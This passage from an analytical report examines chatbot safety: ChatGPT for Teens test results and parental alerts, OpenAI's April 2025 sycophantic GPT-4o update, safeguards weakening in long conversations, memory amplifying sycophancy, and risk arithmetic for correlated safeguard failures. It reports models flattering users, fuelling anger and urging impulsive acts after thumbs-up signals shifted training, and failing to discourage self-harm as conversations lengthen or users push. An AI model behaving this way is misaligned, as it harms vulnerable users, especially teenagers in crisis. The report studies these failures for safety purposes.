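The drop from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotlines is about 20 prompts, which is harder to dismiss, and some topics changed much more than the average. The share of responses naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and from 64% to 32% on psychosis prompts, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, although the share offering any resource stayed at 88%. Changes this large in opposite directions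 look more like the effect of new instructions or a new model than like noise.

The institute can't tell which. It ran its two rounds one after the other, and it acknowledges that any change to the underlying model gets mixed up with the effect of teen mode. This is a serious problem because OpenAI also released its GPT-5.6 update that August. The figures describe what a teenager would have encountered in July and in September, but they don't show that teen mode caused the difference.

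The institute also didn't calculate how often its reviewers agreed with one another. This matters little for the easy check of whether a reply names a hotline, but more for judgments about tone and quality. The institute tested only in the United States and left out voice, image generation and group chats.

OpenAI disputes the finding on hotlines. According to Fried, the company says its own larger-scale data show that under-18 users saw more hotline resources during the period. Both findings could be right, since real teenagers' messages differ in mix from those in a test set, and the total could rise just because more teenagers talked about a crisis.

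The institute found that ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay and generally didn't give out self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. Clinicians judged many of its crisis replies to be sound. The institute still rated the product Unacceptable overall, largely because ChatGPT fell short of a 95% standard for offering help on suicide and self-harm, on psychosis and mania, and on eating disorders. It had also missed that standard before the launch.

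Money from OpenAI is another reason for caution, though it would more likely soften the verdict than harden it. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* says the institute takes funding from makers of products it evaluates and keeps complete editorial independence. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirms that OpenAI is among Common Sense Media's funders.

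ChatGPT is a more plausible example than Grok of the strong claim that tolerable gaps can make an intolerable product. The institute rated ChatGPT Unacceptable on two of eight principles and Grok on seven. Some of ChatGPT's gaps are also of a kind that reviewers accept, such as an age check that performs to industry standards. But the institute ran its crisis prompts on teen accounts and reported no such tests on the accounts with a registered age of 19. It is therefore unknown how much worse a misclassified teenager in a crisis would fare, and the difference could be small if teen mode itself seldom names a hotline.

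### When a parent gets an alert

Parental alerts depend on both the age label and a link between the parent's and teenager's accounts. OpenAI needs the link because otherwise it doesn't know who the parent is. Either of them can end the link, though the parent gets a notice if the teenager does. If software flags a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, trained reviewers look at it before OpenAI sends an alert. The alert names the type of concern but doesn't include a transcript.

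On the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked their accounts and how often the system failed to send an alert it should have sent. Without those numbers, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many teenagers the alerts cover.

The institute tried to find out what triggers an alert. It created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and had testers play four teenagers in crisis. One, aged fourteen, asked for a plan to end her life, and another, aged sixteen, described making herself vomit up to twice a day. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and although all of them were explicit, no parent account received an alert.

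Alerts did arrive during the institute's longer tests. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one account over several weeks, and 541 of them warranted a crisis resource. The parent account received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of which warranted a resource. The parent account again received two alerts, this time within an hour of testing on the topic. Neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and no more came as the crisis messages continued. The institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's accumulated history than on how serious a message is.

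OpenAI objected that the bulk of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", making the findings inaccurate.

ABC News carried that statement on the day the assessment came out. The company had also told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, an older help page, doesn't mention any delay, while the newer one says there may be a delay of "up to a few hours". The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation.

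The objection is a good one for the new accounts, but it doesn't apply to the rest of the assessment. The hotline figures don't depend on alerts, and the accounts with a registered age of 19 had no teen protections to activate. The delay also can't explain the lack of alerts on accounts that had been linked for long enough. The institute didn't say how many of those there were, so it's hard to judge how much evidence is left.

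Its own theory, that alerts require weeks of sensitive conversation, is also uncertain. The accounts that produced alerts had a long history of crisis messages, but they had also been in use for weeks, so the link had plenty of time to become active. The theory also doesn't fit well with an alert that came three hours after the first crisis-level message. An easy way to test it would be to link a batch of new accounts, wait a day and then send the same explicit messages.

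The three-hour delay is a gap regardless of who is right about the trigger. Some parents will link accounts because they became worried that day, and until OpenAI updated its help page, they had no obvious way to learn that the alerts weren't working yet.

### Repairs that open another gap

Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the 201 crisis prompts contained a question, and 28% ended with one. Afterwards, 13% contained a question and 2% ended with one. Follow-up questions can keep a conversation going, so removing them looks like a sensible way to stop a chatbot from holding a teenager's attention.

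In a crisis, though, many of those questions were safety checks. Before the launch, ChatGPT asked whether the user felt faint or had chest pain. It also asked, "Have you taken any laxatives today?" Doctors ask such questions because the answers can change what should happen next. After the launch, ChatGPT asked almost no questions, even in response to a message about a cut so deep that its edges wouldn't stay closed.

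Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company removed the questions to reduce engagement. Replies also became about half as long, so the questions may have disappeared only because the replies were shorter. If the aim was to reduce engagement, the change only partly worked, because ChatGPT kept inviting teenagers to continue the conversation. It told a tester who was describing symptoms of psychosis, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing."

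A team that measured only how often replies ended with a question would have considered this change a success. The institute wants OpenAI to bring back the safety checks for the most serious disclosures. That seems right, because a rule against needless questions can include an exception for someone who may have taken an overdose.

The shorter replies were harder to read. On the same mental-health prompts, the average reading level rose from about eighth grade to nearly tenth, partly because of clinical terms such as "phantosmia". A thirteen-year-old might not understand sound advice to see a doctor urgently.

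More replies also told the teenager to talk to a trusted adult, which is usually good advice but helps less when the adult at home is the danger. The fourteen-year-old in the alert test lived with an abusive father, and one of the testers' messages said he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. For her, a referral to a hotline is not the same as a referral to a parent, and an alert that worked as intended might have made things worse.

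OpenAI also added a reminder that steers teenagers towards study mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut on homework. With study mode off, the reminder appeared in 91% of the institute's runs, and ChatGPT then did the assignment every time (80 out of 80), compared with about 80% of the time before the launch. The reminder worked as designed, but teenagers who ignored it were more likely than before the launch to get the whole assignment done for them.

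## Engagement signals, memory and long conversations

A product can become less safe without anyone removing a safeguard. Engineers may combine several changes that each looked fine and produce behavior that no single change would have caused. A feature may also keep people talking for so long that the safeguards work less well. OpenAI suspects that a combination of changes caused the problems with a ChatGPT update in April 2025. The evidence on long conversations comes mostly from later experiments.

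### The update of 25 April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's engineers often test many small changes to a model's training separately, then combine them into one updated model and test that before launch. This update included better use of user feedback and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person from earlier conversations), as well as fresher data.

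The feedback change affected the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as correctness and safety, and OpenAI added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. That signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

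An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer two points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance one point towards flattery. With any one change, the frank answer still scores one point higher and the model stays frank, but with all three, the flattering answer scores one point higher and training teaches the model to flatter. The behaviour reverses even though the shifts only add up, and a team that tested the changes one at a time would have passed all three. The real changes were messier, and they may not all have acted through the score.

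OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. Its offline evaluations (tests on prepared sets of prompts) generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch covered mostly direct harm by malicious users. The company launched the new version because users had reacted well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

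The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers, as he wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's. That is easy to say in hindsight, but it is hard to justify cancelling a launch over a vague feeling. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in training, so it was a poor way to catch a model that had learned to please people.

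By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### Was the combination to blame?

OpenAI said only that the changes "may have played a part" in combination, and called this an early assessment. The changes "had looked beneficial individually", but without a sycophancy test, that is weak evidence that each was harmless. The thumbs-up signal alone might have been enough to cause the problem. The evidence that memory contributed is even weaker, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

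OpenAI could have run an experiment to find out whether one change or the combination caused the sycophancy. It would have trained eight versions of the model, one for each possible combination of the three changes, including none and all, and given each version the same sycophancy test. If adding only the thumbs-up signal had made the model nearly as sycophantic as the full update, that change alone would explain the episode. The combination would be the explanation if the versions with a single change had stayed close to the old model and the full update had been much more sycophantic. Eight training runs are expensive, and OpenAI would have needed repeats because runs vary. But the public would have learned a lot from even one extra version, with everything except the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI's account doesn't report any such comparison.

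This episode comes closer than Grok or ChatGPT for Teens to supporting the strong claim that tolerable gaps can make an intolerable product. OpenAI's staff reviewed and approved the changes before anyone complained. Their approval would count for more if their tests could have detected the problem.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when its metrics are good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). When it updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it included mental health tests in which simulated users talk with the model.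 OpenAI sensibly runs these tests on the finished model, so they can catch another sycophantic update whether one change caused it or several.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Reminders, follow-up questions and a warm personality encourage people to keep talking. If a model becomes less safe as a conversation grows, these features make people more likely to encounter its least safe behaviour. For example, Grok's companion for teenagers started within limits but became explicit in long conversations.

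Suppose a chatbot mishandles 1% of its first 20 replies in a difficult conversation and 3% of its replies after that. A conversation of 20 replies then contains 0.2 mishandled replies on average. If a new feature lengthens the conversation to 60 replies, the average rises to 1.4, which is seven times as many failures in a conversation three times as long. A content team that tests only the first 20 replies would still measure 1%, and a growth team would see only longer conversations.

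OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. Safety tests often miss this because they are too short. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that multi-turn tests commonly stop after three to ten turns, while *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) notes that real conversations often run to tens or hundreds of rounds.

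The most realistic test of conversation length is *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which uses conversations from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm after using chatbots. The researchers gave each model part of a conversation and had it write the next reply, then repeated the test with more of the earlier messages included. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

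Some of this could be imitation, since a model that reads hundreds of bad replies may continue in the same style. Moore and colleagues tried to separate imitation from the effect of length by accounting for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. An extra 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. They found no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping people to cause harm. Most of the earlier replies came from GPT-4o, and a newer model might have kept the conversation from getting that far.

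Averages over a whole conversation can hide changes in a model's behavior along the way. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Half took place in the ordinary ChatGPT interface, where research assistants pasted in messages from a simulated user. In that interface, the two models suggested outside help about equally often overall, so a single score would have rated them the same. But GPT-4o suggested help most often around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 suggested it more as the conversation went on, which is much better for someone who is getting worse.

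A model can also fail in a long conversation because it never connects warning signs that appear one at a time. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) simulated a user slowly drifting into psychosis and sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to each of 15 models. Anthropic's three Claude 4.5 models began to treat the situation as a mental health problem between days 3 and 6, and soon advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Two versions of GPT-5.1 first did so on days 7 and 14, settled on that view only in the fourth week or just before it, and never advised stepping away. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never recognised the problem.

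Each model had only one conversation, so the exact days could differ on another run. GPT-5.1's results are still relevant to engagement because it recognised that the user was ill and kept offering itself as the helper, much as ChatGPT for Teens kept inviting teenagers to continue after it had mostly stopped asking follow-up questions.

### Do newer models hold up better?

Newer models have improved in some ways, but not consistently. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of replies, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o on the same conversations. GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% for the chatbots in the original conversations. However, GPT-4o did worse on delusions than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed more relationship-building behaviour than the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

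In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A 95% rate of safe responses can't rise by 50%, so the later test must have been harder or the models must have become less reliable. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so it's impossible to tell how often ChatGPT still fails.

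One of the changes in May was the "safety summary", a short note about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. Without it, ChatGPT could miss the connection when a user mentions suicide in one chat and asks an apparently innocent question in the next.

Results from later in 2026 are mixed. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that a new system prompt for its own app, claude.ai, had largely fixed this and other problems. People who use the same models through another company's product may not get that protection. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models.

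*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, from the same month, reported much worse results for models under attack. When a user kept pushing, safety fell as low as 15% in the longest conversations tested, and a safe first reply did not reliably predict what came later. Most users don't push like that, but a desperate person who keeps asking for the same thing might, without thinking of it as an attack.

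### What memory leaves out

Memory can save a user's mistaken belief without the correction that came with it, and so bring the mistake into a new chat that would otherwise have started fresh.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) created conversations in which a simulated user held a mistaken or immoral view. They then asked models related questions that had a right answer, giving them either the full conversation or only what a commercial memory system had saved from it. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 abandoned a right answer for the user's view in 5.7% of cases with the full conversation. With only the saved memories, the rate was 18.1% to 41.2%, depending on the memory system. The increase was much smaller on science and medicine, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

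The memory systems saved a few short statements, mainly about what the user believed, and often lost the assistant's objections. The rate for one system, Mem0, dropped from 42.1% to 6.9% when the simulated user accepted the assistant's correction during the conversation. A company can reduce the problem by saving both sides of the conversation or a summary of the whole exchange. Bensal and colleagues found that both approaches helped.

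Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in some models using data from real users. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, they had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave several models either a student's conversations or a memory profile drawn from them. The models advised on ten everyday conflicts adapted from an internet forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

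| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

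The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. If so, the problem is easy to fix by changing the instruction. The result for GPT-5.1 also shows that a model can have a memory profile without becoming more agreeable.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a more alarming figure in *PersistBench*, a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on tests for sycophancy caused by memory. They searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so this isn't an estimate of how often memory causes trouble in everyday use. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found a milder effect. Personalised models validated users' feelings more and hedged more, but they weren't more willing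 to accept the user's framing of a situation.

### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial of 981 people who talked to ChatGPT. Those who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after allowing for their scores at the start. The fact that the trial was randomised does not by itself show that heavy use caused the harm.

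But the participants chose how long to talk beyond a five-minute minimum, so people who were getting lonelier for other reasons may have talked to ChatGPT more. The researchers randomised only what people talked about and whether they used text or one of two voices. The questions they registered in advance were also about these two factors, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The study also had no group without a chatbot, as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out. Few participants used ChatGPT heavily, and average use was about five minutes a day, with a maximum of 28.

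The randomised part of the trial is less worrying. People assigned a chatbot with an expressive, engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those using text. Yet they were less dependent on the chatbot than text users who spent the same amount of time with it. This comparison is slightly unreliable because the voice itself affected how long people talked, but it doesn't support the idea that every engaging feature makes people dependent.

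Evidence of cause and effect is better for a chatbot's personality. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions raised both sadness at the end of conversations and the wish for future AI companionship by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They did not measurably improve emotional or social health. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats mostly made no difference.

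These effects are modest, were found in ordinary adults, and concern attachment more than illness. But Kirk and colleagues also found that people's enjoyment of the relationship-seeking versions faded, with their lead in ratings of how engaging they were shrinking from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. A company that trains its model on thumbs-up ratings, which are largely first impressions, would overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month.

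People may also use a chatbot for longer because it helps them. OpenAI says its goal isn't to hold people's attention, and it added reminders to take a break during very long sessions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 45% of participants came to both like and want the AI more, as one would expect with a good product. Another 23% wanted it more while liking it less, a possible sign of dependence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more fell into this second group. Both groups would probably look like successes on a chart of time spent.

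Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so this would be roughly 1.2 million people.

No study has yet followed the whole path from an engagement feature, through longer conversations and weaker safeguards, to someone's injury. The trials of attachment set or encouraged a level of use, and the tests of long conversations mostly used scripts, simulated users or old transcripts. A company could fill much of this gap with data it already has. When a growth team tests a new reminder or a warmer voice, it learns how much longer conversations become, and the safety team could run its tests at that length before the feature launches.

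## How to calculate whether gaps add, multiply or share a cause

The cases of Grok, ChatGPT for Teens and the April 2025 update of GPT-4o do not show how much of the risk came from gaps acting together. A company with the right numbers could work this out with little more than multiplication. Choosing those numbers is difficult because a failure rate measured across all users may be badly wrong for the users whom another safeguard has already missed.

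### Safeguards in sequence

Some harms happen only if several safeguards all fail. Suppose the invented social app with the diet-advice chatbot has an age check, content rules, an output filter and a check on what the feed promotes. A teenager's strict meal plan then spreads through the feed only if all four fail. The probability of this is

The probability that all four safeguards fail is P(age check fails) × P(rules fail, given that the age check failed) × P(filter fails, given that both failed) × P(feed check fails, given that all three failed).

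If four safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

But the failures are unlikely to be independent when teenagers lie about their age to get adult answers. Suppose the rules fail in 50% of the cases the age check missed, the filter fails in 40% of the cases that also got past the rules, and the feed check fails in 50% of the cases that got past all three. The chance that all four fail is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 1 in 100. Each safeguard can still have an overall failure rate of 10%, so each team could correctly report the same figure as before.

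The range of possible combined failure rates widens as a company adds safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, and in one case in ten if they always fail together. They are writing about methods for preventing catastrophes from highly capable AI, but the arithmetic is the same for a diet chatbot.

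They conclude that a less reliable method is often worth more if it fails in different circumstances from the others. Suppose an age check misses 10% of teenagers and a company can add one of two filters. Filter A fails for 5% of teenagers, all of whom the age check also misses. Filter B fails for 20%, regardless of what the age check did. Then 5% of teenagers get past both safeguards with filter A, but only 2% (20% of 10%) with filter B.

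Dependence can also reduce the combined risk. If a team builds a filter for teenagers with adult accounts and tests it on them, the filter may fail less often for those teenagers than for everyone else.

### When one cause disables several safeguards

Engineers rarely know all the conditional probabilities. The international standard IEC 61508, on the safety of electronic systems, suggests a shortcut called the beta-factor model. It splits each safeguard's failures into a share β that comes from a common cause, which disables every safeguard at once, and a remainder that is independent. If each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

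β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

If four safeguards each fail 10% of the time and β is 10%, the chance that all four fail together is 0.01 + 0.09⁴, or about 1 in 100. That is a hundred times what it would be if all failures were independent, even though 90% of each safeguard's failures are.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that all four safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 900 |
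| 10% | About 1 in 100 |
| 50% | About 1 in 20 |
| 100% | 1 in 10 |

When β is 10%, adding a fifth safeguard that shares the same cause barely lowers the joint failure rate, because the common cause still disables every safeguard in 1 case in 100. Halving each safeguard's failure rate would only halve the joint rate, while reducing β from 10% to 1% would cut it to about a ninth.

The model is crude because real causes often disable some safeguards and leave others working. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a bomb that had four safety mechanisms and fell from an aircraft. The fall disengaged one mechanism, the aircraft's breakup disabled two more, and the last one held. A product team could account for this by estimating a separate β for each group of safeguards that share something.

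Safeguards in an AI product can depend on the same account label, as in ChatGPT for Teens, or on the same classifier. If the classifier that blocks messages about self-harm also selects which conversations human reviewers see, slang it doesn't recognise gets past both the filter and the reviewers. A long conversation could also be a common cause if it weakens the model's safety training and pushes early warning signs out of the part of the chat that a filter reads.

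The written policy is a less obvious common cause. Suppose it covers extreme fasting but omits strict meal plans. The people who train the model, build the filter and grade the safety tests all work from the same document, so they will probably all miss the meal plans.

A shared specification can cause independently written programs to fail on the same inputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program independently, and found that the programs often failed together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs and found 429 on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. They traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Using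 different models and programming languages didn't remove the overlap.

Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, reducing the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been less than one. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed, so the others averaged more than 400 failures each. A company that adds a second or third safeguard may therefore get nearly all of the expected benefit or none, depending on which ones it combines.

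Better models may not make shared failures less likely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write, defend and test software, cites evidence that more capable models make more correlated errors. It also notes that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If a new model halves *p* from 10% to 5% but doubles β from 10% to 20%, the common-cause term stays at 1 in 100. Every component would score better in its own tests, but the product would be about as likely as before to fail completely.

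IEC 61508's method for estimating β is for electronic hardware, so a product team would have to estimate β itself. It could send the same requests to every safeguard and count how often they fail together. This takes many requests when joint failures are rare, but even a rough count is better than assuming β is zero.

### Two definitions of interaction

Some gaps can make harm worse without letting a request through a filter. For example, a daily reminder may make a bad diet plan more dangerous. In such cases it is easier to compare how much harm occurs with each gap alone, with both and with neither.

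Suppose that out of every 1,000 users, the app harms 1 over a year with neither gap, 2 with the reminders alone, 3 with loose diet rules alone and 6 with both. Epidemiologists write these rates as R00, R10, R01 and R11, where the first digit shows whether the reminders are present and the second shows whether the loose diet rules are.

They would then measure interaction in two ways. The additive contrast is

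R11 − R10 − R01 + R00 = 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2.

The reminders alone add 1 harm per 1,000 users and the loose rules alone add 2. Adding both to the starting rate of 1 gives 4, but the actual rate with both is 6, so the combination accounts for 2 extra harms per 1,000 users.

For the ratio, each rate is first divided by R00 to give a relative risk, or RR:

RR11 / (RR10 × RR01) = 6 / (2 × 3) = 1.

A result of 1 means no interaction on this scale. The reminders double the harm whether the diet rules are strict or loose.

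*Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) gives a medical example with the same proportions, in which the risks are 4%, 8%, 12% and 24%. It also shows an interaction on the additive scale and none on the multiplicative scale. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) explains that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one scale. Saying that two gaps "interact" therefore means very little without saying on which scale.

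Compounding also depends on what the separate assessments would lead someone to expect. If the baseline is 1 harm per 1,000 and two teams report that their gaps add 1 and 2 more, a manager will expect a total of 4 and be surprised by 6. If the teams report instead that their gaps double and triple the harm, the manager can multiply and will expect 6. Many reviews end in a pass or a fail, so the manager has no numbers to combine.

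Suppose the company tolerates up to 4 harms per 1,000 users and the rate without either gap is 1. One gap alone raises the rate to 2 and the other alone raises it to 3, so each is tolerable, but together they raise it to 6. This can happen without any unusual mechanism. If two independent safeguards work in sequence, doubling one failure rate and tripling the other makes joint failures six times as common. The arithmetic doesn't establish whether the gaps in real products are this large, or whether companies set their limits this close to the rates that single gaps produce.

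A ratio well above 1 would suggest that the safeguards are not independent. If the rate with both gaps were 12 instead of 6, the ratio would be 2, and the company should look for a reason. For example, the reminder system might be selecting users who had just received a diet plan.

### Which scale suits which decision

The additive scale is the right one for deciding where to spend money because it measures how many people a fix would protect. In the example, removing the reminders prevents 1 harm per 1,000 users where the diet rules are strict and 3 where they are loose, so a company that can remove them in only one of two countries should choose the one with loose rules. The ratio gives no reason to prefer either country, since removing the reminders halves the harm in both.

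Relying on the ratio alone can even lead to the wrong choice. VanderWeele and Knol use data in which the risk of lung cancer per 1,000 people was 1.1 for non-smokers without asbestos exposure and 6.7 for those with it, compared with 9.5 and 45 for smokers. The additive contrast is large, at 29.9 per 1,000, but the ratio is only 0.78. Asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's risk by about 6 and a smoker's by less than 5, so someone looking only at ratios would clear asbestos from non-smokers' homes first. That would prevent 5.6 cancers per 1,000 people, while clearing it from smokers' homes would prevent 35.5 per 1,000.

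Ratios are more useful for investigating causes, as with the reminder system, and for applying a result to a different group of users. If teenagers start from a rate of 5 per 1,000 instead of 1 and the gaps multiply harm as before, their rate with both gaps would be 30 per 1,000. This assumes the multipliers are the same for teenagers, which still needs to be checked.

VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both measures. They cite a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, only one of which reported an additive measure, probably because standard statistical software produces ratios automatically. A safety team that runs the usual regression on its test results could easily omit the additive measure too.

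### From failure rates to the number of people harmed

A rate per 1,000 users doesn't show how many people a product harms. That depends on exposure too:

expected harms = users × requests per user × failure rate × audience per failure × chance of harm per person reached.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula for cyberattacks. It multiplies how often attackers try by the probability that every step succeeds and by the damage from a successful attack. It estimates each step's probability given that the earlier steps succeeded, and it can represent a common cause, such as an attacker's skill, as one factor that influences several steps.

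They also acknowledge leaving out a connection between two of their terms, which is that easier attacks would probably attract more attackers. This connection also matters for products that publish their output, because users copy requests that worked, as they did with Grok. Multiplying a fixed number of requests by a failure rate would have underestimated how many images Grok produced.

Different teams usually control different terms of the formula. If the growth team increases requests by 50%, the content team lets the failure rate rise by 50% and the feed team increases the audience by 50%, expected harms rise to about 3.4 times their old level, even though nobody approved an increase that large.

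The diet chatbot can serve as a full example, with all numbers illustrative. The company has a million teenage users and tolerates up to 5 harms a month from diet plans that the chatbot gives to teenagers with adult accounts. The company then buys a cheaper age estimator, sends daily reminders, loosens the diet rules for adults and lets the feed promote the chatbot's posts.

| Illustrative figures | Before the change | After the change | Monthly harms with only this gap open | Monthly harms with only this gap closed |
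|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of teenagers the age check takes for adults | 2% | 4% | 2 | 18 |
| Monthly requests for a strict diet per misclassified teenager | 0.05 | 0.075 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Share of those requests the bot grants | 10% | 30% | 3 | 12 |
| People who read each plan, including the teenager who asked | 2 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Chance that a reader comes to harm | 0.5% | 0.5% | – | – |

Before the changes, the age check misclassified 20,000 teenagers, who made 1,000 requests a month. The bot granted 100 of those requests, 200 people read the plans, and 1 person came to harm. Each change alone keeps monthly harms below the limit of 5, so each passes its review. Together, the changes multiply harm by 2 × 1.5 × 3 × 4 = 36, raising it from 1 to 36 harms a month.

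Adding up the four reviews would have given 7.5 harms a month. That estimate is far too low, but it is already above the limit, so a manager with a list of the four increases could have seen that something was wrong without knowing how the gaps interact. Adding the increases is an easy first check, but a product can pass it and still be over the limit.

The last column helps the company choose a repair. Undoing the feed change prevents 27 of the 36 harms a month, although the feed team's review estimated that the change would cause only 3. Because 9 harms a month would remain, the company has to close a second gap. Restoring the strict diet rules would then bring the total down to 3.

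The example assumes that misclassified teenagers ask for strict diets as often as other teenagers. If the company measured the request rate on all its teenage users, and those with false birth dates ask twice as often, every figure for harm in the example doubles, and the total becomes 72 a month. The four changes still multiply harm by 36, so a test for interaction would give the same result. But the loose rules alone would now cause 6 harms a month and the feed change alone 8. Neither should have passed its own review, but an error in another team's figure would have made both look tolerable.

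The feed could cause a similar error if it shows the plans mainly to people who linger on posts about dieting, because the 0.5% may greatly understate how vulnerable those readers are.

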